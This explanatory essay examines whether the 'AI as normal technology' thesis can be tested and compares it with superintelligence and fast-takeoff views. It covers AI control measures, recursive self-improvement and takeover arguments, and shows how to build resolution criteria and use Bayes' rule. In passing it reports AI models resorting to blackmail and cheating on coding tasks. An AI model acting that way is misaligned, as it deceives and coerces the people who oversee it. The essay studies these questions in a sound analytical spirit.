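# Testing the claim that AI is normal technology, and who bears the burden of proof

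## What the normal technology view says

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) will change most of economic life, as electricity and the internet did, but over decades and with people in charge throughout. The name comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argued against the tendency they saw in both optimists and pessimists to treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps soon far more intelligent than people.

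Narayanan and Kapoor mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription. They regard today's AI as a tool, not a humanlike mind, and the prescription is that people can and should stay in control of it. This combination makes the view somewhat awkward to test, because observations can count against a description or a prediction, but advice can only be good or bad. Whether people follow the advice also affects the prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism (the idea that a technology fixes its own social effects) and think that human choices will largely settle how AI turns out. If people ignored the advice and then lost control of AI, a defender could say that the prediction was never fairly tested.

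### From a language model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on a sequence of four stages, adapted from older theories of how new technologies spread. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Innovation* is the use of those methods to make products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the spread of that use through the economy, along with the changes in organisations, laws and habits that it requires. Each stage has its own pace, so rapid invention does not necessarily lead to rapid diffusion.

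In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses software to illustrate the whole chain and names a way to measure each stage. Language models that can write code are the invention, and researchers measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. An AI code editor, which lets a programmer use the model while writing code, is the innovation. To find out whether it helps, researchers need "uplift" studies, which compare people's work with and without the tool. Then individuals start to make simple apps with AI, and surveys can measure how common this is. The last stage is "extreme personalization", presumably software made to order for each user. Researchers could detect it only through economic indicators.

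Each step has its own delays. Researchers herd around popular ideas and neglect others. A model that can solve a coding problem may still fail too often for a company to sell a product built on it. Users need time to learn, firms have to reorganise, as factory owners did when electricity replaced steam, and laws and norms have to catch up. Testing adds more delay where mistakes could do serious harm. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who studies the pace of AI progress, discuss products such as self-driving cars, which can only be improved by learning from their failures in real conditions. Cotra says that developers must wait for the data, and that the public may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving, which took more than two decades, with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games in hours by playing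 against itself.

Programming is also where AI has advanced furthest, which makes it a somewhat difficult case for the framework. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan granted that AI now writes most code. He divided a software engineer's work into three layers of roughly equal size: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking it, maintaining it and answering for it. He said engineers now spend less time on the writing and more on the other two layers. Mounk wondered whether that only reflects the present stage of the technology, since firms built around AI from the start might organise themselves quite differently and hand over much of the deciding and checking as well.

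The same chain fits other professions. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model, then a legal research tool built on it, then law firms widely adopting the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor applied the framework to legal services and software engineering in essays from 2026.

### Three claims

Three claims in the essay matter most for anyone who wants to know whether the view is right.

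Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society gradually, over decades, even if its capabilities keep rising quickly. Their argument is strongest for highly consequential tasks, such as medical decisions, where safety concerns and regulation limit the use of AI.

**People and organisations keep control without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs.** Much AI safety research aims at *alignment*, which means giving an AI system goals that match what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on *control*, meaning external limits and checks that work whatever goals the system has. These include audits before and during use, monitoring that lets a person step in when a system misbehaves, and ordinary security practice, such as giving a program no more access than its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*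 (2025) that control without alignment does not even seem particularly hard. They expect control to make up a growing share of paid work. They oppose drastic policies such as nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. Narayanan thinks nonproliferation would make any eventual shock more sudden.

**There is no fast takeoff.** A takeoff is a period of rapidly rising AI capability, and a fast one would leave institutions little time to respond. The usual proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does the research faster. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI research will more likely be automated gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. They also doubt that recursive self-improvement would matter as much as others suppose, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful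 AI lie outside the AI, and a better technical design would not remove them. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### What the view does not claim

The word "normal" has been contentious. Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity seems, in some senses, pretty abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor have partly conceded the point. They write that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have made clear what they were arguing against.

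Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label "AI skeptic". Narayanan compares AI's likely scale to that of electricity and the industrial revolutions, and expects AI to do to cognitive work what they did to mechanical work. The two describe their expectations about jobs as at the more aggressive end of economists' predictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also do not claim that AI is about to stop improving. Interest in their essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, which they called strange because their argument for slow effects had never depended on capabilities stalling. Nor do they think that AI's social effects are predictable. The popularity of AI companions and the cases of delusion among chatbot users that the press calls "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the wave of AI election manipulation that many people had forecast did not happen.

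Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but they decline to predict what comes after it. They argue that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial society would need, but futile to try to predict computers. The world they describe is a median outcome, the middle of the range they consider possible, and they attach no probabilities to it.

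### The superintelligence view

The rival position, the superintelligence view, holds that AI may soon far exceed people at most tasks and transform or endanger the world within years. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared twelve days before the normal technology essay and describes the coming years in deliberately concrete detail. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had, mainly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. The same team, the AI Futures Project, later replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect recursive self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce models that overturn any calculation about what AI cannot do. They are not very concerned about slow diffusion through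 the wider economy, because the adopters that matter most in their scenario are the AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces. They argue that a company with superintelligence could use it to clear other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. They consider the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend valuable early on, while AI is close to human level, but hopeless against a system much more capable than its overseers.

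### People who accept only part of it

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that anyone who mixes the two positions may end up with an inconsistent hodgepodge. But they also say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a person can coherently accept one set and doubt the other. Mounk instead separates the speed of change, on which he strongly agrees with Narayanan, from its eventual scale, on which he is not yet sure whether they agree.

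Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating labour, so they do expect AI to change work. But in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will gain power gradually. They see a long continuum between a powerless AI and one that could take over the world, and they place Microsoft somewhere in the middle because it is hard to shut down but couldn't conquer anyone. They therefore expect developers to be able to find and fix faults along the way, as engineers did with cars and planes, though they don't commit to the process taking decades.

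Even the AI Futures Project agrees with one part of the case against a fast takeoff. Its model has no discontinuities, meaning sudden breaks in the curve. Its members compare the growth they expect to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Both camps can therefore call growth "gradual" while expecting very different rates.

### Can either side be tested?

Critics of the superintelligence view often complain that its warnings are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would show them to be false. Barnett and colleagues make this complaint at length about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems built with present methods will acquire alien goals and, once they are more powerful than people, kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about the weaker systems that come first,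 since they think it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. Without such predictions, good behaviour by today's AI is no evidence against the warnings, because an AI with terrible goals might behave just as well for now. They point out that one could reason the same way about a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, since a poisoner would bring them too.

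The charge is a little too strong. Yudkowsky and Soares do list observations in their favour, including models that resorted to blackmail and models that cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are human failings, and so are evidence against *alien* goals. Both sides evidently think that the behaviour of current systems bears on the theory, but they did not agree, before the results came in, which behaviour would count for it and which against.

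Barnett and colleagues also fail to distinguish two burdens of proof when they conclude that the book is a poor basis for understanding reality or for guiding public policy. The *epistemic burden of proof* is the duty to give evidence before others must believe a claim, and the *practical burden of proof* is the duty to give evidence before they must act, or refrain from acting, on it.

It is fair to ask the same questions of the reassuring position, which also affects policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal. The AI Futures Project reports that it could not get them to name a probability of transformative AI by any date. Its members had to guess a timescale from the analogy with industrialisation and electricity, which came perhaps 50 to 100 years apart, and could not tell whether Narayanan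 and Kapoor would accept a figure as low as 25 years or as high as 200. When people from that camp ask what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will be pretty much like 2025. They decline to offer a scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think such forecasting makes sense only within the other worldview. They have also told readers that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their position, and that many people find its core almost tautological.

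"AI as Normal Technology" aims to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, even though the view sounds compatible with any outcome.

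## Which of its claims could turn out false

In the first three parts of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, on speed, work and risk, Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "predict" for seven forecasts of their own. They expect slow diffusion to remain the norm in high-consequence tasks. They expect AI to far surpass people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, and not to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also expect people to invent more ways to control AI, a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling it, and market forces to be the main cause of that shift.

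None of the seven predictions has a date or a number. But the ones about forecasting and persuasion name a task and a human opponent, so researchers could hold those contests now, and they could check the one about diffusion in medicine or criminal justice year by year. Those three predictions meet the aim, and the rest hardly do. The aim also doesn't fit well with the essay's opening note, where Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview, not defending a proposition.

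### Sorting the sentences

For each sentence, a reader can ask what Narayanan and Kapoor would have to see before they took it back.

If no evidence could make a claim's proponents give it up, the claim is probably a definition. "AI as Normal Technology" discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the sense of a single system that can do all economically valuable tasks. It argues that a task loses much of its value once a machine can do it, so people move on to other work and AGI gets further away as automation advances. By that definition, AI could take over every task that people did in 2025 and still not be AGI.

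A causal claim fails if the cause is present and the effect does not follow. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system which takes commands too literally would never get near important decisions, because it would fail in less important settings first. If such a system passed its early trials and then did great damage, that would count against their argument. We can test a claim that compares AI with people by having them compete at the same task, but we can test a forecast only if it gives a date. For a recommendation, we can check the reasons behind it.

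Many of their sentences combine a factual claim with advice. They say that AI is a tool people "can and should" remain in control of, and that societies probably "will not (and should not)" let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people and organisations. In the 2025 guide, they say that many limits on the power of AI "are (and should be)" external to it. A reader who agrees with the advice may not notice that the factual claim still needs evidence, so it helps to separate the two. The claim that societies will not allow such experiments is a forecast, and a government that allowed them would refute it, even if its decision was unwise.

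The table applies this to ten claims from the 2025 essay.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it | When anyone could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)" | Dated forecast, with a vague date | AI reorganises most of the economy within about ten years | Failure could show in any year, success not before the 2040s |
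| "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks" | Forecast without a date | Hospitals, courts or insurers quickly hand many important decisions to new kinds of AI | Year by year |
| AI can "blow past human performance" in "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" | Comparison with people | AI far surpasses experts at a large share of tasks on a list drawn up beforehand | Once both sides agree on a list |
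| AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events | Comparison with people | AI clearly beats a team of trained forecasters on the same questions | Within months, as the events happen |
| The same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest" | Comparison with people | AI gets more people than skilled persuaders do to act at real cost to themselves | Soon for modest costs, perhaps never for dangerous acts, which no ethics board would allow |
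| "control is primarily in the hands of people and organizations" | Forecast without a date, joined to a recommendation | AI systems make major decisions that nobody can stop or reverse | At any time, possibly too late to help |
| "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense" | Causal claim | Firms with weak controls keep gaining customers and profits | Within a few years, sector by sector |
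| A gradual automation of AI research is more likely than "a singular, discontinuous moment" | Forecast without a date | Progress speeds up abruptly once AI takes over the research | At any time |
| In no useful sense is AI more intelligent "than people acting with the help of AI" | Definition | Nothing, because people who use AI get the credit for its gains | Never |
| "Policymakers should reject nonproliferation" | Recommendation | Nothing directly, but the reasons would weaken if wide access to powerful AI did more harm than restriction | After long experience, if then |

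An economic upheaval in 2029 would refute the first claim's timescale of "decades", but years without one could not confirm it before the 2040s. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Paul David's history of electrification, in which electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central generating station. The same lag from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would last until about 2062.

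The comparisons with people have a different weakness. They depend heavily on words like "meaningfully" and "relatively few". Narayanan and Kapoor admit that making these predictions precise takes some care, since they don't know how much slack to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is a large part of forecasting skill, so an AI that beat people mainly by being better calibrated would still have beaten them at forecasting. If a defender could subtract that advantage after the contest, the prediction would be much harder to prove false than it looks.

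The forecast about jobs has the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying tasks for AI to become a bigger part of people's work, and they write that this might count as control, depending on how broadly control is defined. Under a broad definition, almost anyone who writes instructions for an AI system is controlling it, so the forecast comes true as soon as AI is widely used.

The claim about business sense is firmer, and the essay gives evidence for and against it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four self-driving car companies and find that the safer ones did better. Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But they also describe social media, where companies arguably neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms and market forces did not correct them. They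 explain the difference partly by how easily people can trace harm back to a product. That suggests a narrower claim that is easier to test but less reassuring: poor control hurts a company's business when customers can see that the company caused the harm.

### What would follow from a failure

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will be much easier to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, especially if worries about superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. An AI that was far better than humans at talking people into harmful acts would therefore weaken the case for continued human control, but it would hardly affect the forecast of slow economic change.

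They made the same separation in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asked whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson accepted their view of the labour market, citing low unemployment and ordinary economic growth, but rejected their view of the risks. Their answer, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), points out that their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion. Attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt a new capability, so the argument about misuse rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

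This is a good answer to Thompson, but it also weakens the case for AI as normal technology. If attackers can skip the slow part, decades of gradual economic change would be no evidence that AI is safe. The separation between the two arguments is also hard to reconcile with the remark in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the view, if wrong, is more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong, because two arguments that hardly overlap could easily fail one at a time.

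### Four versions of the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor have restated the view several times since April 2025, and some of the restatements make it harder to refute.

The largest change of this kind came in the September 2025 guide, which places the core of the thesis in its causal framework, the chain from invention to diffusion, rather than in any specific impact of AI. According to the guide, anyone who shares this causal understanding subscribes to the thesis. This removes several ways the thesis could be wrong, because AI could now win the forecasting contest and leave the core intact. The guide accurately calls what remains "a very weak claim", which is more likely to be true but also rules out less.

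In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also write that the framework holds even if AI begins to improve its own capabilities. The framework would be wrong if self-improving AI removed the external limits on its power within a few years.

A third change in the guide concerns *irreducible error*, the part of a prediction's error that nobody could remove because the outcome is partly chance. In the essay they argued that human forecasters are already close to it. They now explain that it was never a fixed number, because better polls, for example, make better forecasts possible. This clarifies the claim without changing it. They also suggest that advances in AI may improve both sides of the contest. But if the human team may use the strongest AI forecaster available, AI can hardly ever beat the team by much, because the team can always copy its answer. The better version to test is the essay's,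 which allowed the human team only "simple automated tools".

In his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is some future discontinuity, such as one through recursive self-improvement. This takes back the guide's 2025 claim that the framework would hold even with self-improvement. The exception is reasonable, since few theories of technology would hold after every imaginable shock, but the keynote's summary does not define what counts as a discontinuity. If AI transformed the economy in five years, a defender could call that the discontinuity and say the framework had been right until then, unless a definition had been written down beforehand.

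In the keynote, Narayanan also made the bolder claim that no milestone a company might reach in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. This could also turn out false, and it makes no exception for self-improvement. But it is fairly hard to refute, because it rules out only sudden job loss for everyone. Half of all office workers could lose their jobs over three years without refuting it.

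Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation, and listed four theses that define its worldview. They regard advanced AI as a transformative general-purpose technology. They expect the pace of social transformation to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They think existing institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. And they favour a broad range of defences in which resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, becomes central.

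The first thesis is mostly a clarification, since Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity from the start. The last two are largely value judgements and advice. The thesis about pace is the one that could turn out false. Unlike the 2025 forecast, it compares two speeds and leaves out "decades". Omitting the timescale removes one way of being wrong, though they link the thesis to the original essay and so have presumably not given up the forecast. The comparison adds another way, because a sector in which use jumped with every better model while organisations barely changed would count against it. None of the four theses repeats the forecast that people will stay in control.

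The November announcement adds a programme of repeated tests that could count against its claims. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They plan to regularly give AI agents long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers start to accept such papers, the chasm will be visibly closing. This programme is probably the most useful addition since the two contests in the original essay.

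### What critics make of it

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an online essay by a critic of the view, calls the forecasting and persuasion predictions testable and argues that the evidence is already beginning to contradict both.

The critic also objects to comparing AI with people who have AI to help them, calling the comparison "approximately true by construction" because every improvement in AI also helps the human side. After the chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted teams of a person and a computer, and argued for years that they could beat the strongest computer alone. The critic says the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded that machines win at chess, which they attribute to speed, and they argue that speed matters little in most other areas. The critic answers with protein structure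 prediction, where speed was not the obstacle. Human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a fair objection to their explanation, but someone would have to list the tasks where machines win to settle whether they are "relatively few", and one more example cannot do that.

The critic also charges that Narayanan and Kapoor contradict themselves by accepting that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely while predicting that AI won't beat trained people at certain tasks. Both claims can be true if performance on those tasks has a ceiling, as it does in predicting a fair coin toss, where skill doesn't help. Whether elections are enough like coin tosses is an empirical question, and the critic is right that people may be badly placed to judge how random the world is before a better forecaster has tried to predict it.

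Observation can't settle some of the disagreement. The critic grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But the critic thinks slow adoption is a fact about institutions and is weak evidence about the technology, which could arrive slowly and still change what it means to be human. Narayanan and Kapoor had in effect already answered this in the guide, where they wrote that they were not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones and meant only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. On that reading, the title of their essay is a recommendation, and no evidence about 2035 could refute it.

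The critic also argues that AI already has access to consequential decisions, and gives its use by the United States armed forces as an example. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. That is a respectable reason, but it means their forecast that people will keep control of AI doesn't cover one of the areas where losing control is more likely.

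The exchange with Scott Alexander, who replied for the AI Futures Project, was less productive. Alexander argued that evolution on the African savannah did not select for the best possible forecasting ability, so there should be plenty of room to do better than people. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that they had meant the ability of trained teams with data and tools, not biological ability, and that they don't think computation gives machines the kind of advantage in forecasting that it does in chess. They added that after several readings they still could not tell where they and Alexander disagreed. Both sides might have found out sooner if they had named a team, a set of questions and a margin of victory.

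### A framework can be useful without being falsifiable

The causal framework is hard to refute, but it could still be useful. People use many ideas that no observation could overturn, such as the division of a company's costs into fixed and variable ones. The value of such ideas depends on whether they help people find things out.

Kapoor and colleagues discuss the prediction that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic may reply that the slow part is the clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety. Kapoor and colleagues start their analysis from that reply. They ask which parts of drug testing could be made faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation, and how regulators might have to change. Researchers using the framework would focus on the trials whether the cures take five years or fifty.

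The four-stage framework is compatible with almost any timeline because it doesn't specify how long the delay at each stage will last. A new method would transform an industry in two years if each stage took six months, or in forty if each took ten years, and both would fit the framework. The forecast of decades comes from the history of electricity, computers and the internet, together with the assumption that AI will resemble them. Readers can therefore accept the four stages, which many apparently find obvious, without accepting the forecast.

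Narayanan and Kapoor expect their claims about non-technological barriers to be tested much more severely once AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields, because a lack of capability could then no longer explain slow change. They regard such capability as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. In the guide, they describe plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents reach that point.

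## How to turn a claim into a test

Most forecasts about AI are at first so vague that quite different outcomes could satisfy them. To be testable, a forecast needs *resolution criteria*, which are rules for deciding whether it came true by a set date, using a named source.

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that slow diffusion will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks. The table lists, in order, the steps for testing this forecast in hospitals, with invented figures.

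| Step | Entry for the hospital forecast | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a quantity | Share of US hospitals where AI gives some patients a diagnosis that no clinician checks | One person counts pilot projects and another counts patients |
| Set a threshold | 20% | A result of 8% looks fast to one side and slow to the other |
| Set a date | 31 December 2029 | Anyone can ask for more time |
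| Name a source | One annual survey of hospitals, and a second in case the first stops | Each side picks the survey it likes |
| Choose a comparison | The years that hospitals took to reach 20% with electronic records | "Slow" has no meaning on its own |
| Write down what each side expects | Probability of passing 20%: 5% on the normal technology view, 30% on the superintelligence view | Nobody knows which side the result favours |
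| Publish everything before the data arrive | A dated public page | Either side can fit the rule to the result |

Defining the quantity to be measured usually causes the most trouble. A doctor who approves two hundred AI diagnoses an hour has checked them in some sense, and the criteria have to specify whether that counts. An easy way to find gaps in the criteria is to make up five or six results and ask one person from each side of the debate to apply the criteria to them. If they disagree about the made-up results, they will probably disagree about the real one.

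*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar template for research proposals. Four language models read small groups of related papers and proposed studies by filling in six fields: a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest adequate test, the decisive measurement, a result that would support the hypothesis and a result that would refute it. The refuting result need not be a number, as long as the comparison and the contradicting observation are clear. Requiring a refuting result made the models' proposals easier to audit, but no better. Precise criteria probably have the same effect on forecasts about AI, making a bad forecast easier to spot without improving it.

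### "Never" and "some day"

A single case would refute the claim that no AI system will ever seize control of a company from its owners, but no number of years without one could prove it. The claim that AI will some day beat people at every task would be proved if that happened, but nothing could refute it, because it sets no deadline.

The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on claims that a single case can refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he read scientific laws as prohibitions, so the conservation of energy means "there is no perpetual motion machine". He admired Einstein's theory of relativity because it implied that light bends towards solid bodies, which the physics of the time made very unlikely. He thought psychoanalysis could explain any human behaviour and so predicted none. He insisted that "criteria of refutation have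 to be laid down beforehand".

A claim that something will happen "some day" can be tested once it has a date, because it then rules something out. The claim that AI will beat people at every task by the end of 2035 would be false if people still won at any task in 2036. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of "decades" already rules out a transformed economy before the 2040s or so, but it rules out nothing after that.

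Popper accepted that in practice one contrary observation is never enough, since the observation may itself be mistaken. Testing has to stop somewhere, and it stops when people decide to accept some statement of fact. He compared that decision to a jury's verdict, which follows rules and which a court can later overturn. In resolution criteria, the named source settles the facts as a jury would, so the criteria should also state what happens if the source later corrects its figure.

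### What to blame when a prediction fails

Newton held that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with his other assumptions, this implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In the nineteenth century, Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that this result did not refute the projectile hypothesis. It showed that at least one of the assumptions was wrong, but not which one, and physicists determined to keep the projectiles could have changed another assumption instead. Duhem compared a physicist with a failing theory to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

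The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), writing that "any statement can be held true come what may" if its defenders change enough of their other beliefs. They can even claim that they hallucinated the contrary evidence.

Suppose that 40% of hospitals pass the test in the table by 2029. A defender of the normal technology view might answer that regulators unexpectedly stopped requiring a clinician's signature. If AI research has not sped up by 2032, a critic of that view might answer that a war cut off the supply of chips. Either excuse could be true. Both sides can allow for this by listing side assumptions, such as a steady supply of chips, in the criteria, with a way to check each one, and agreeing that the question is void if one fails.

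But not every event can go on the list of those that void the question. Narayanan and Kapoor count regulation among the causes of slow diffusion. If regulators gave way within three years, the forecast would have failed for a reason they had ruled out, and they could not fairly call the question void. A chip war can go on the list, because hardly anyone's argument for superintelligence depends on peace in the Taiwan Strait, even if the timetable does.

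Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, offers a standard for excuses that come up only after a test. Such an excuse is acceptable if it produces new predictions and at least some of them succeed. He thought scientists are right to protect the "hard core" of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. For example, when a planet strays from its calculated path, a Newtonian may suppose that an unknown planet is pulling on it and work out where that planet must be, which others can check with a telescope. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxists, who had explained after the event why the first socialist revolution came in backward Russia, and whose explanations, he said, led to no new discoveries.

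Suppose AI spreads through offices faster than a defender of the normal technology view forecast, and the defender replies that most of this use is shallow. This reply is a good repair to the view if the defender also says what shallow use implies, for instance that a survey next year will find most users spending less than an hour a day with AI. The repair succeeds if the survey finds this. Likewise, someone who moves their forecast for superintelligence from 2027 to 2032 and blames a shortage of computing power should say what will speed up, and by how much, once the shortage ends.

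Lakatos thought a research programme might need decades before it predicted anything new. His favourite success was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, seventy-two years ahead by Lakatos's account. He also thought people could honestly stick to a failing programme if they kept the record public. This gives both camps plenty of room to keep their views, perhaps too much, because he didn't say when they should give up. A government that has to decide something next year can't wait decades for a prediction to be tested.

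### How far an observation should move anyone

Most claims in this dispute contain a "probably", which no single observation can strictly refute. Evidence can still make one view more or less likely, and Bayes' rule says by how much:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation under one view divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a reader considers the two views equally likely, and then something happens that had a probability of 0.9 under the first view and 0.8 under the second. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so the odds go from even to 1.125 to 1. The reader's belief in the first view therefore rises from 50% to 53% (1.125 ÷ 2.125). If the event's probability under the second view had been only 0.2, the ratio would be 4.5 and belief would rise to 82%.

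Under the first view, the event was 90% likely in both cases. Its probability under the rival view differed, so the criteria should include that probability too. An observation is a *discriminating test* if one position makes it much more probable than the rival position does.

"No upheaval yet" is so far little evidence for either view. The AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years, so neither its view nor Narayanan and Kapoor's required an economic upheaval by December 2026. The next table shows how the same observation becomes stronger evidence as time passes. The probabilities are again invented. Each row starts from even odds rather than from the previous row's result, because a quiet decade already includes its quiet first years.

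| No upheaval by the end of | Probability on the normal technology view | Probability on the superintelligence view | Belief in the normal technology view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 51% |
| 2028 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 55% |
| 2031 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 68% |
| 2036 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 86% |

With these figures, an upheaval in 2026 would have lowered belief in the normal technology view from 50% to 17%, because the probability of an upheaval was 0.01 on that view and 0.05 on the other. The same test can be quite informative or nearly worthless, depending on the result.

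The later rows depend on the superintelligence side publishing its figures now and keeping to them. If its members push the expected date back by a year every year, each new year looks like the first row. A critic has to guess the figures in the other column, so the calculation is only as reliable as that guess.

Weak evidence can add up. If ten independent observations each have a likelihood ratio of 1.125, their combined ratio is about 3.2, enough to raise belief in a claim from 50% to 76%. The observations must be independent, so ten articles about the same productivity figure count as one.

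### Claims about decades

We would have to wait until 2045 to learn directly whether change was slow. The usual substitute is an early indicator, something we can observe now that tends to go with the later outcome.

The four stages from invention to diffusion suggest some possible indicators. Researchers could measure the hours of work that people do with AI, which are more informative than the number of people who have ever tried it. They could also count firms that have reorganised jobs around AI, or track productivity in the industries that adopted it first. The most useful indicator may be the lag between when AI can do a task reliably and when, say, a fifth of the relevant profession uses it for that task. This lag should stay long from one generation of models to the next if the delays come from organisations and laws, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but it should eventually shrink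 if AI itself can help clear the obstacles, as the AI Futures Project expects of superintelligence. A lag that kept shrinking would give researchers early evidence against the claim that diffusion will take decades.

An indicator always distinguishes between two views less well than the outcome it stands in for. Suppose an upheaval within ten years has a probability of 5% on the normal technology view and 70% on the superintelligence view. Observing the upheaval would give a likelihood ratio of 14, and a reader who started at even odds would then give the superintelligence view a probability of 93%. Suppose also that an indicator appears 80% of the time when an upheaval is coming and 30% of the time when it is not. The indicator's probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 on the superintelligence view and 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.325 on the normal technology view. Observing it gives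 a likelihood ratio of only 2, which moves the same reader to 67%. The 80% and 30% are also assumptions of the kind Duhem described, and either side can blame them later for an unwelcome result.

Early data are also a poor guide to where a trend will end. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States, adoption has since reached about 92%. Modis had offered the figure as notional, and the error came less from the fitting than from the lower part of an S-curve looking almost the same whatever its ceiling. Two technologies might both start at 1% of users and grow by a little over 60% in the first year, but have ceilings of 40% and 90%. On the standard (logistic) curve, they would reach 6.4% and 6.9% after four years,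 a gap that a survey could easily miss, and 32% and 56% after ten years.

Tests based on adoption are also weaker at distinguishing the two views. Slow adoption in hospitals would support the normal technology view's account of hospitals, but it would hardly count against the superintelligence view, whose best-known scenario takes place mainly inside the AI companies.

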